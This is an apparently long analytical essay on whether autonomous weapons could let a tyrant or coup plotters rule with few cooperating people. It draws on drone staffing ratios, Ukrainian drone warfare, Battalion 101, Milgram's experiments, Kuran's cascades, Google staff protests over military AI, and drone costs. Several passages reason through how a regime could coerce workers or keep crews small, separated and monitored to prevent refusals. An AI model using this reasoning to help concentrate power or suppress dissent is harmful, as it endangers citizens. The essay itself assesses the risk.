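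But the 168 people looked after several aircraft, not one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives almost the same number, about 170, for one "combat air patrol" of Predators or Reapers, meaning constant cover of one area. Several aircraft take turns, since the average flight lasted about 18 hours in 2008, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2008). The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists four aircraft for one patrol. If 168 people serve four aircraft, each aircraft needs 42, fewer than half as many as an F-16.

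Both sides could therefore cite a ratio that supported their case. A participant in the thread suggested that flight hours matter for reconnaissance and attacks on hidden targets, while the number of aircraft matters for air combat and short strikes. The same distinction applies to repression. A regime that wants to watch a restless city around the clock needs flight hours, which drones provide with relatively few people. Plotters who need many machines over a few buildings at once would care about how many people each machine requires and how many machines a crew can launch in one evening.

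The jobs these people did are more informative than the totals, because software can take over some jobs much more easily than others. In 2008 the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could already take off, cross an ocean and land automatically, yet it needed more people than the Predator. *Apples and Oranges* gives about 260 for each patrol, including some 160 analysts who interpreted its pictures. Automatic flight had removed the pilot's work from much of the journey but had not reduced the analysts' work. If image-recognition software replaced all the analysts, each patrol would still need about 100 people.

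Many of those who remain would be mechanics. The Guardian's list includes a maintenance group of 55 and a video crew of 30. *Behind the Scenes With Predator*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described how 64 maintenance staff at Balad in Iraq kept Predators flying day and night while many of the pilots sat in Nevada. The staff specialised in avionics, weapons, communications and ground equipment. The long flights that make drones efficient per flight hour also wear out the aircraft and give the mechanics more work.

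### Small drones and swarms

The drones that matter most in Ukraine are much simpler than a Predator. A typical attack drone is a quadcopter that a pilot steers through video goggles and crashes into its target. The crew usually has two to four people, including the pilot, a navigator and somebody who fits the battery and warhead. They can launch one drone after another, so the number of people per drone is a poor measure of how much damage they can do. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of these drones failed to reach their targets. A crew therefore had to launch, on average, 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrived. Guidance software that halved the failures would make every crew considerably more effective without making it smaller.

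On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had brought close to them in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it had used 117 drones, with a corresponding number of operators. The operation also took more than a year and a half to prepare, so the drones were far from being an army without people.

Swarm software reduces the number of people needed per drone by letting drones divide up a task among themselves. A Ukrainian officer told The Wall Street Journal in September 2025 that software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, allowed three people to run a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. The missions usually involved three drones, or one per person, and sometimes as many as eight, or nearly three per person.

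Trials away from the battlefield have gone much further. In 2021 the American military research agency DARPA tested a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots at an army base in Kentucky. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues found that one person could supervise it, with only brief periods of overload. But other people had to lay out the machines, charge their batteries and repair the broken ones, and nobody was shooting at the swarm or jamming its radios. The ratio of one person to a hundred machines therefore covers only command and leaves out the people needed for upkeep.

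Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that machine learning already lets weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. They point to loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target, most of which need no human control after launch. They also warn that machines which replace "boots on the ground" threaten representative government unless countries adopt careful safeguards. But their evidence concerns roles at the front, and an army doesn't shrink when a soldier leaves a trench to fly drones from a cellar. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024 by its government's count. In January 2025 Zelensky said that it had 880,000 people under arms, and it was still short of infantry. A domestic tyrant would not have all the needs of a country fighting a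 major power along a thousand-kilometre front, but the war has so far given no sign that drones let an army do without large numbers of people.

### Ground robots

Wheeled and tracked robots matter more than aircraft for holding streets and buildings. They have also started to do work that counts as operational autonomy, since most of Ukraine's ground robots carry ammunition and food to forward positions and bring back the wounded. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Remote operators steered the machines and other soldiers loaded and maintained them, but nobody outside the brigade seems to have published a count of the people involved.

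A robot that delivers supplies replaces a driver or a porter only if it doesn't need a remote driver. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the American army announced in 2017 that it wanted fully automated convoys between 2021 and 2030. Civilian trucking suggests how difficult this is. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. These trucks drove on well-mapped motorways in a friendly country, and people loaded them.

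Charging is more automated. Several companies sell docks where a small drone can land, recharge and take off again with nobody on site. American police departments use them to send camera drones to emergencies, though a remote pilot still supervises the flight. A repressive government could use similar docks for surveillance with very few staff. Resupplying attack drones is harder to automate, because each flight uses up the drone and its replacement needs a live warhead.

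### Factories and the claim that AI could replace the workers

Forethought expects that the AI in its scenarios, which is far more advanced than today's, could design and manufacture powerful weapons "without any human involvement". Its report describes a single process in which AI automates research, then other mental work, and then physical work, using factories full of general-purpose robots. Mental and physical work should be considered separately because progress in automating them has been so uneven.

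Design is mostly work at a computer. Programmers write the control software, and engineers draw the parts, simulate how they behave and review test results. AI systems already do a good deal of the programming in commercial companies, and could do the same for a weapons project. The 2013 headcount used Microsoft's 97,811 employees to represent the programmers, and this is now the most outdated part of the estimate. Planning is also computer work. The sceptic who stressed supply and maintenance argued that an army needs strategic decision-makers, and guessed that robots could not fill that role for at least twenty years, or until 2033. Physical testing still needs people, because somebody has to take a prototype to a range, crash it and collect the wreckage.

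Factories have used robots for decades and still need many workers. South Korea has the highest density of industrial robots in the world. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it had 1,012 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, compared with a world average of 162. These robots weld, paint and move parts along a fixed line, and they do best when a factory makes the same thing for years, which is difficult in wartime. Ukrainian workshops change their drones every few months as the enemy adapts, and they assemble many of them by hand from imported motors, cameras and circuit boards.

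Russia's authoritarian government still relies on many workers to make drones in very large numbers. Its main factory for long-range attack drones, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, employs teenagers from a nearby technical college and has recruited young women from Africa. Ukrainian military intelligence said in November 2025 that the site was due to receive about 12,000 workers from North Korea. That claim comes from Russia's enemy and may be wrong. But Russia's own military television channel has shown the student workers, and an automated factory would have little need for them.

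General-purpose robots could in principle take over such work, because they can move from task to task as a person does, but they are at an early stage. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked ten-hour shifts for several months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture and contributing to about 30,000 cars. The robots repeated one movement at one station, and the figures come from the company that sells them. Repair is harder, since each breakdown is different and a mechanic has to find the fault before fixing it. Until robots can do every step of making robots, from mining to final assembly, people in ordinary factories will have to build the robots that would replace them.

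### Putting the figures together

In January 2025 Anduril, an American weapons company, announced a plant in Ohio where it planned to employ about 4,000 people and produce tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year. If it makes 20,000 a year, each system takes about 360 hours of work in the plant. Suppose that suppliers of engines, chips and batteries bring the total to 900 hours, and that a machine lasts five years. The building term in the formula is then 0.1, or one permanent worker for every ten machines.

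The crew term depends on how many machines one person can control, repair and supply. Each crew position that must be staffed at all times takes 4.2 employees, as the guard post does. The next table uses 1.6 million machines, the number that would match 6.8 million soldiers and police if the machines ran around the clock.

| People on duty | Crew employed per machine | Crew and factory workers in total |
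|---|---|---|
| One per machine | 4.2 | 6.9 million |
| One per 10 machines | 0.42 | 0.8 million |
| One per 100 machines | 0.042 | 0.2 million |

With one person on duty per machine, roughly what the Ukrainian swarm crews achieved, a robot army needs slightly more people than the soldiers it replaces. With one person per ten machines, the total falls by almost nine-tenths, to between the thread's 539,000 and its critic's 1.5 million. With one per hundred, most of the remaining people work in factories, so automating the crews further would hardly reduce the total unless the factories changed too. The inputs are guesses, and a robot that can search a house and arrest somebody would probably take more labour to build and mend than the average product of the Ohio plant. But the ratio of crew to machines affects the total far more than any of the other guesses, and no army has yet shown that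 one person per ten machines is enough when mechanics are counted.

By the same arithmetic, a coup needs very few people. At one person per ten machines, 2,000 machines need 200 people on duty for a single night, and the factory workers will have finished their part long before. Even at one person per machine, the plotters need only about as many people as Yoon sent to the assembly.

Upkeep also matters less over a short period, and how much less depends on the machine. A small quadcopter flies for about half an hour on a battery, so a walkout by the crews would ground a fleet of them almost at once. A Predator can fly for about a day without refuelling. Drones with automatic charging docks could keep operating for weeks before their motors and propellers wore out, which might give a new government time to hire other mechanics.

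## Why ordinary people take part, and why some refuse

A coup with 2,000 machines might need only a few hundred people to carry it out, but controlling a hostile country would take at least hundreds of thousands. A tyrant would have to find these people and keep them working. The participant in the 2013 thread who made the headcount thought recruitment would be easy because some people have no conscience.

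### The one-in-twenty estimate

The participant said that one person in 20 is a sociopath. The army needed about one person in 200, so there would be ten candidates for every job. A critic corrected the share of sociopaths to one in 25 and objected that a defect in moral reasoning doesn't turn anyone into a minion. The participant replied that people already take jobs they never wanted, such as bagging groceries. In the participant's view, conscience or the law keeps most people who dislike their jobs out of better-paid crime, but a sociopath cares about neither and will build killer robots if the pay is better.

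The psychiatric diagnosis closest to "sociopath" is antisocial personality disorder, which affects an estimated 0.2% to 3.3% of people in a given year, according to the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5. The manual lists seven signs, including repeated lawbreaking, lying, impulsiveness, failure to hold down a job and lack of remorse. A diagnosis requires at least three, so a person can have the disorder and still feel remorse. The signs don't include willingness to serve a tyrant, and several would make someone a bad employee on a project that depends on careful work and discretion. In a 2002 review of prisoner surveys, Seena Fazel and John Danesh found the disorder in 47% of the men, so many of the people a tyrant might be expected to recruit are in prison.

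Even at the highest estimate, only about four million of the 120 million Americans fit for military service would have the disorder. To fill 539,000 jobs, the tyrant would have to hire about one in seven of them, without a list of who they are, and find enough programmers and aircraft mechanics among them. At the lowest estimate, hiring everyone with the disorder would fill less than half the jobs.

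But a tyrant doesn't need sociopaths if ordinary people will do the work. One of the sceptics in the same thread argued that dictatorships don't rely on sociopaths. He said that 97% of the men in a German police battalion had been willing to shoot civilians.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The battalion consisted of about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and the police had drafted most of them because the army considered them too old for the front. Many were dock workers, truck drivers or warehousemen, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. In the 1960s and early 1970s, investigators questioned 210 former members. The historian Christopher Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, used their testimony to reconstruct the unit's first massacre.

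At daybreak on 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp tearfully told his men that they had orders to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. After a pause, one man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward. The others surrounded the village, drove the Jews to the market place and shot them in the forest until dusk.

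A dozen men out of 500 is between 2% and 3%, so the 97% in the thread seems to count everyone who did not step forward at dawn as willing. Many of those men later tried to get out of the shooting. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, and a few stayed near the trucks trying to look busy. Others shot one or more people and could not continue, or deliberately fired past their victims. In his 1992 book *Ordinary Men*, a chapter of which The Montréal Review published in 2024, Browning estimated that perhaps 10% and certainly no more than 20% of the battalion did not become killers. Even this estimate may be too high, because it relies on what the men told investigators two decades later about whether they had committed murder.

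The men who refused did not suffer much for it. The day before the shooting, a reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business told Trapp's adjutant that he could not take part in shooting women and children. Trapp gave him other work and protected him afterwards, and when he went home to Hamburg he was in line for promotion. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. After the war, defendants in hundreds of trials claimed that disobedience would have meant a concentration camp or death. According to Browning, none could document a case of such punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

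One man who shot said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Browning considers this pressure to conform the most important factor. The battalion had to carry out the shooting in any case, so a man who stepped out left the unpleasant work to his comrades. He also seemed to be judging them. Those who refused usually said they were too weak to kill, which avoided the accusation that they thought themselves too good to do it. Careers also mattered. The lieutenant and a craftsman with his own workshop both said they could refuse more easily because they had businesses to return to and did not need promotion in the police.

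The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), but argued that a murderous form of antisemitism had spread through German society long before the war, so most of the policemen thought the killing was right. He pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered and to photographs in which the killers looked proud. Browning had already acknowledged that the men hardly mention antisemitism in their testimony and that this silence is impossible to interpret. They had a strong reason not to mention it, because under German law killing out of racial hatred could count as murder, which carried a heavier sentence. Browning countered Goldhagen by noting that a few Luxembourgers served in the battalion and seem to have behaved like the Germans. Ukrainian, Latvian and Lithuanian auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited in prisoner-of-war camps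 also did much of the later killing.

If Goldhagen is right, a tyrant needs a population that already hates the intended victims, which a plotter cannot create in a few months. If Browning is right, an ordinary unit is enough, provided its members care what the others think of them. Either way, a domestic tyrant would have difficulty because most of the victims would be fellow citizens. One policeman at Józefów asked to stop when he discovered that his second victim, a mother with her daughter, was a German from Kassel. He found this out because he was standing next to her. The operator of an armed machine would not be that close, and so might not find out.

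The refusals at Józefów saved hardly anyone, because the officers could always replace a man who refused. If a machine needs a crew of four and each member independently has a 15% chance of refusing, the chance that all four cooperate is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. But if the tyrant can replace anyone who refuses, a force with 15% refusers loses only 15% of its people. Refusal therefore hinders the tyrant most when the person who refuses has a rare skill, or when others refuse at the same time.

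### Milgram's experiments and their critics

The participant who made the headcount also cited Stanley Milgram's experiments as evidence that people will use lethal force without any coercion. Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began them in 1961. A volunteer read out word pairs to a man in another room and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and increasing the voltage each time, up to 450. The man was working for Milgram and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat used up to four prompts, from "please continue" to telling the volunteer there was no other choice. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts.

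Milgram also varied the situation, and the results differed so much that no single obedience rate describes them. Browning gives most of these results in his comparison with the battalion.

| Version | Share who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room | about 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer has to force the victim's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |
| Volunteer does a supporting task while somebody else gives the shocks | over 90% |
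| Two supposed fellow volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |

The sceptics' main reply to the claim that machines cannot mutiny was that the machines' crews can. But the crews would do supporting tasks, such as changing batteries and fitting motors, far from the people the machines attack. Milgram's volunteers obeyed most readily under those conditions. A robot army would have fewer people who could refuse than a human army, and each would probably be less likely to refuse than a soldier facing a crowd.

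Later researchers have repeated only part of the procedure, for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger, at Santa Clara University, stopped the experiment at 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. In 2009 he reported that 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. In 2017 a Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński found that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten buttons on a shorter scale. These results suggest that people have not changed much since the 1960s, though we can't tell from them how many would have gone to 450 volts.

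A more damaging criticism came from Milgram's own archive. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts and argued with people who wanted to stop. In 2020 Perry and three colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant that Milgram had left out of his publications. In 18 of 23 versions, volunteers who fully believed that the shocks were painful stopped earlier, on average, than those who had doubts. Some of the obedience that Milgram measured therefore came from people who suspected that nobody was being hurt. Doubt cannot explain all of it, because when Charles Sheridan and Richard King asked 26 students to give real shocks to a puppy in 1972, 20 went to the maximum.

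Milgram thought that people obeyed because they entered a state in which they saw themselves as instruments of somebody else's will. The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose of the work. They point out that the fourth prompt, the only one that is plainly an order, worked worst. In Burger's study, nobody who heard it went on. When Milgram later wrote to his volunteers to explain the experiment's purpose, many replied that they were glad to have helped science.

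If Haslam and Reicher are right, a tyrant faces a different recruitment problem from the one in the thread. Orders alone would not get much work out of a crew, so the tyrant would need a cause the crew already supports, such as national defence or restoring order during a crisis.

### Five routes to cooperation

A tyrant can get people to cooperate through belief, pay, routine, ignorance and fear. Most helpers in the historical cases had more than one of these reasons. The reasons differ in how long they last and what would end them.

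Belief is the most convenient motive for the tyrant, because convinced people work hard without supervision, but it is hard to create. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the German police, required officers to give their men an ideological lesson every week. Browning examined the surviving materials and doubted that they turned anyone into a killer. Some pamphlets urged readers to marry early and have many children, advice that did not apply to middle-aged fathers. A decade of public propaganda had probably affected the men more. Engineers who believe they are defending their country need no such lessons, but they may stop working when they learn that the machines have a different purpose.

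Pay works on people who don't believe in the project, provided they need the money. It can fail with people who have another income, as the refusers with businesses in Hamburg show. A good programmer who can get another job within a month is about as free to refuse as the craftsman with his own workshop, and freer than a factory worker in a town with one large employer. High unemployment therefore helps a tyrant recruit.

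Routine makes people feel that their own part is harmless. After Józefów, Battalion 101 mostly surrounded ghettos and forced people onto trains, while auxiliaries did much of the close-range violence and death camp staff did the killing. The policemen remembered Józefów with horror but described these later operations with detachment. According to Browning, they typically said, "I was only in the police cordon there." Those operations led to tens of thousands of deaths. Almost every job in a robot army could feel like standing in the police cordon, especially if the same crews had spent years servicing the same machines for ordinary patrols.

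Some people help without knowing what they are helping with. Young African women, for example, took what they thought were ordinary work placements and ended up assembling drones at the Alabuga factory in Russia. A tyrant can rely on such ignorance most before the machines are used, because a builder may never find out what they are for, while an operator sees the target or hears about it on the news.

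Fear requires guards, and people who work out of fear do as little as they safely can. In the German trials, men who had acted for other reasons also used fear as an excuse. But the danger of refusing can be real. Major General Xu went to prison for refusing to lead his troops into Beijing. Fear is the only one of the five that a tyrant could use on people who understand the project and hate it. The thread's most original suggestion was that machines would let fear spread by itself.

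### Coercion by a growing circle

The participant suggested that a few operators would use armed machines to force more people to become operators, who would then coerce others. If running one machine takes c people, and one machine can keep g people at work under threat, each round multiplies the number of operators by g/c. If a machine needs two people and can guard six, the number triples each round. Fifty loyal operators could force 150 people to join them, those 150 could force another 450, and the fourth round would bring in about 4,000.

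A sceptic objected that the people in the second round would themselves control the weapons. Threatening a base's crew with that base's drones makes no sense, because the crew would have to launch them. A tyrant could order the next base to attack, but that would start a civil war within the tyrant's own forces. The sceptic then asked why the scheme should work better with drones than with rifles.

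Rifles look better by the ratio g/c. One man with a rifle can guard perhaps ten unarmed prisoners, so each round of capturing and arming prisoners would multiply the force by ten. But once he arms the prisoners, any of them can shoot him. A few armed groups have tried this anyway. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in northern Uganda, abducted tens of thousands of people, many of them children, and forced them to carry supplies and fight. It terrorised the region for years, but a large share of the captives escaped, and the group never came close to ruling the country.

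Machines that accept commands only from authorised people could remove this obstacle. A worker forced to charge batteries or replace propellers would never hold a weapon they could use. Nazi Germany ran weapons factories in roughly this way. At Mittelbau-Dora, SS guards forced concentration camp prisoners to build V-2 rockets in underground tunnels, and about 20,000 of the camp's 60,000 prisoners died. Some prisoners sabotaged the parts they made, and the SS hanged people on suspicion alone. Forced labour still produced thousands of working rockets, though many others failed, and the prisoners could not use them against their guards.

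This answers the sceptic's question about rifles, but only for some of the workforce. The circle could grow to include mechanics, loaders and factory workers, but not the people with authority to command the machines, because they could turn them on the tyrant or switch them off. Those people would need some other reason to cooperate. Each round would also take time, and the rest of the country's armed forces would probably attack the first base long before the tyrant reached the fourth. The method is therefore more useful to a ruler who already controls most of a country's machines and wants to keep reluctant staff at work than to a plotter with fifty followers.

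### When fear spreads and when it collapses

A small armed group can frighten a much larger one only while the larger group's members do not act together. The participant also wrote that people who don't realise how many others disagree with a tyrant will probably comply. The economist Timur Kuran developed this idea in detail in a 1991 article and in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person holds in private.

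In Kuran's model, each person will oppose the regime openly once a certain number of others are doing so. This number, the person's threshold, depends on how much they dislike the regime and how much they fear punishment. Take a crew of ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person refuses to work whatever the others do. Nobody else will join until two people have refused, so the protest ends with one. Now suppose one person becomes slightly braver or angrier and will join after one refusal instead of two. That makes two refusals, which brings in a third person, then a fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have stopped work. The crew's opinions have hardly changed, and a spy who had recorded every private conversation might still have failed to predict the outcome.

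Kuran used the model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He cited a survey in which East Germans were asked whether, a year before, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes but not so quickly, and 76% said they had been completely surprised, though people may have misremembered their earlier expectations. The model is better for explaining the surprise than for making predictions, because no one can measure thresholds in advance.

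Trapp's offer at Józefów looks like the beginning of such a cascade. One man stepped out, Trapp protected him, and ten or twelve others followed within moments, but then the cascade stopped. Most of the policemen who refused later did so privately, to their sergeant, or by shooting badly. This gave other men much less encouragement, especially as those who refused said that they were weak, not that the killing was wrong. In the version of Milgram's experiment with two rebellious colleagues, the colleagues refused in front of the volunteer, and nine in ten volunteers stopped as well.

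A tyrant with machines could make cascades of refusal rarer by keeping crews small, separating them and monitoring their messages. If the machines could run for weeks without mechanics, the regime would also have time to find a strike's organisers. But if the force depends on 200 people, a single cascade among them may be enough to stop it, and people who work together in a small group know a good deal about what their colleagues really think.

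### Google's employees and military AI

People who build military technology can also refuse, long before a tyrant gives any orders. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition protesting against the company's work on the project, and about a dozen resigned. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had some 85,000 employees at the time. After the protest, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the company removed this promise from its website in February 2025.

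The dispute returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept broader military uses. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders not to permit domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. The Decoder initially counted 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist.

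In April, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to oppose a contract for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power". More than 600 people signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Within days, Google signed the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the contract's terms, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

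An anonymous researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, that the letter eventually had around a thousand signatures. Alphabet now employs about 190,000 people, so roughly one in 200 signed, compared with almost one in 20 in 2018. The smaller share does not prove that fewer people objected. Nolan said that the company had since closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened employees' bargaining power. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had never heard about the contract because management did not announce it.

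Several researchers then left. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori had joined the company to make electricity grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She told the BBC that her colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google denied this and said it had channels for raising concerns and rules against retaliation. If Liguori is right, the number of signatures understates the opposition, as Kuran's theory predicts.

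The company these people worked for was selling software to an elected government, not a tyrant, and the DeepMind researcher said that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. But their position is close to that of the engineers who would build a robot army in good faith. A general-purpose model improves for every customer, so someone who works on electricity grids or office software may also be improving a military system. They cannot refuse only the military part, and they cannot see how the Pentagon uses their work on a classified network.

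### Whether refusal stops a project

After Google withdrew from Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and the American military now uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to identify potential targets. The Pentagon had even more companies to choose from in 2026, when OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's and only Anthropic refused. Nolan notes that Google can now defend its contract by pointing to the competitors that accepted.

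With several suppliers, the government needs only one to agree. If seven companies decided independently and each had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The letter in February was meant to solve this problem by asking rival companies to "stand together". It failed, even though its signatories came from two companies that compete for the same contracts.

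Refusal can still slow a project down. Google stayed away from this kind of work for several years, and the Pentagon had to rely on companies that may have been less capable at the time. Protests also alert the public to contracts it might have missed. A DeepMind employee told Nolan, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), that the aim was to make controversial projects too costly to continue. Refusal works best when the workers are scarce. Few people can train the most advanced AI models, while many can assemble a drone, so a hundred researchers might set a project back more by leaving than a thousand factory workers would.

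That advantage may not last, because AI is already better at software development than at any other part of a weapons project. The researcher told Nolan that falling headcounts had made internal protest harder. Resignations also remove the people most likely to object later. Similarly, the police battalion passed orders for the killings to its dissenting lieutenant's deputy and eventually sent the lieutenant home.

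Employees at DeepMind's London office are now trying to gain influence without leaving. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union balloted its members there, and 98% of those who voted supported a bid for recognition. Google rejected the bid but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks disappointed the staff, and on 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported on 1 December that a vote among about 1,200 employees would take place soon.

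One of the union's demands is that individuals have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Trapp offered his men a similar choice in incomparably worse circumstances. Those who accepted did not have to shoot, but the people they would have shot were killed anyway. An individual right would let an engineer refuse the work with a clear conscience and keep their job, but a colleague would do it instead. A strike would be harder for managers to work around, because the colleagues would stop too. But this union would represent employees at only one laboratory, and the Pentagon already has contracts with five other companies.

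## What a robot army costs and who can pay for it

A tyrant who finds enough engineers and mechanics still has to pay them and buy the machines. One critic in the 2013 thread thought the project was impossible because it would cost trillions of dollars and nobody has that much.

### The estimates from 2013

The critic multiplied 1.5 million workers by $100,000, roughly an average Microsoft salary, and got $150 billion a year. The American military had spent many years developing the Predator, so the critic assumed that a robot army would take decades, which brought the total to trillions. With the corrected headcount of 539,000, the same salary gives about $54 billion a year, or a little over $1 trillion over twenty years. Hardly any private person could pay $54 billion a year for long, but it was about a tenth of the American military budget at the time.

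Labour costs depend on salaries as well as headcount, and Microsoft pays its programmers far more than a Russian or Chinese factory pays its workers. Paying 539,000 people $20,000 each would cost about $11 billion a year.

Another sceptic estimated the upkeep after a worried participant asked how long the American government would need to build 100 million killer robots. The sceptic answered that it would never build them. Even at $6,000 a year each, maintenance would cost $600 billion a year, about the whole military budget. The sceptic thought the real figure was about a thousand times higher. At $6 million each, the bill would be $600 trillion a year, around five times world economic output.

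The sceptic was thinking of aircraft like the Predator, and argued that the price of military aircraft had risen faster than the military budget since the Second World War. The participant asked whether robots in storage would need the same maintenance. Small attack drones would not, because they need little more than a dry shelf and an occasional battery charge.

A hundred million robots, about one for every three Americans, is also far more than the task requires. If robots could do the same work as people, 1.6 million of them working around the clock could match an occupying force of 6.8 million people. Their upkeep would total about $10 billion a year at $6,000 each, or about $10 trillion at $6 million each. Whether anyone can afford a robot army therefore depends mostly on the kind of machine it uses.

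### What the machines cost now

Ukraine's defence minister said that its forces would receive 3 million small attack drones in 2025, nearly two and a half times as many as the year before, according to Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the industry's capacity at more than 8 million a year, across more than 160 companies. President Zelensky has since claimed a capacity of 10 million drones of all types, with plans for 20 million, according to TechRadar. The army has received far fewer drones than the factories could make. The council did not give a price, but journalists have usually reported $400 to $500 for a basic model without its warhead.

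American drones of a similar type cost about ten times as much. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program orders drones from manufacturers that win its competitions. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the program budgeted $150 million for 30,000 attack drones in the first round, which is $5,000 each. The average target price in the second round was still about $5,000. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reported targets of $5,500 in one category and $4,500 in the other, for about 56,000 drones.

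The Pentagon expected the price to fall. It originally planned to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, or just under $3,000 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By June 2026 the budget was $1.1 billion and the aim was to field more than 200,000, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The program's second round had harder tests, including night flights, so the drones may have improved while the price stayed the same.

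Larger aircraft cost much more. The FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, costs $55,000, and its maker builds about 3,000 a month, according to Odessa Journal's *Production of Ukrainian FP-1 drones has caught up with Shaheds*. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the manufacturer of the Valkyrie, an American combat drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, has claimed it can build several hundred a year at $2 million to $5 million each.

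| Machine | Price of one | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Ukrainian attack drone | $500 | 2 million |
| American attack drone | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| FP-1 long-range drone | $55,000 | 18,000 |
| Valkyrie combat drone | $2 million to $5 million | 200 to 500 |

If a single-use quadcopter counts as a killer robot, sceptics can no longer safely answer "never". Factories making 10 million a year would have made 100 million after ten years, though almost all of those drones would be gone by then.

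### What the Pentagon wants to spend

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $53.6 billion is in a separate spending package, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides that amount as follows.

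| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics, including leased sites and containers | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, training and upkeep | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would buy machines. Excluding defence against other people's drones, the Pentagon wants to spend about $1.33 on moving, supplying, controlling and staffing the machines for every dollar it spends buying them. The 2013 sceptics were right that the purchase price is only part of the cost, but the other costs are about as large as the price, not a thousand times larger.

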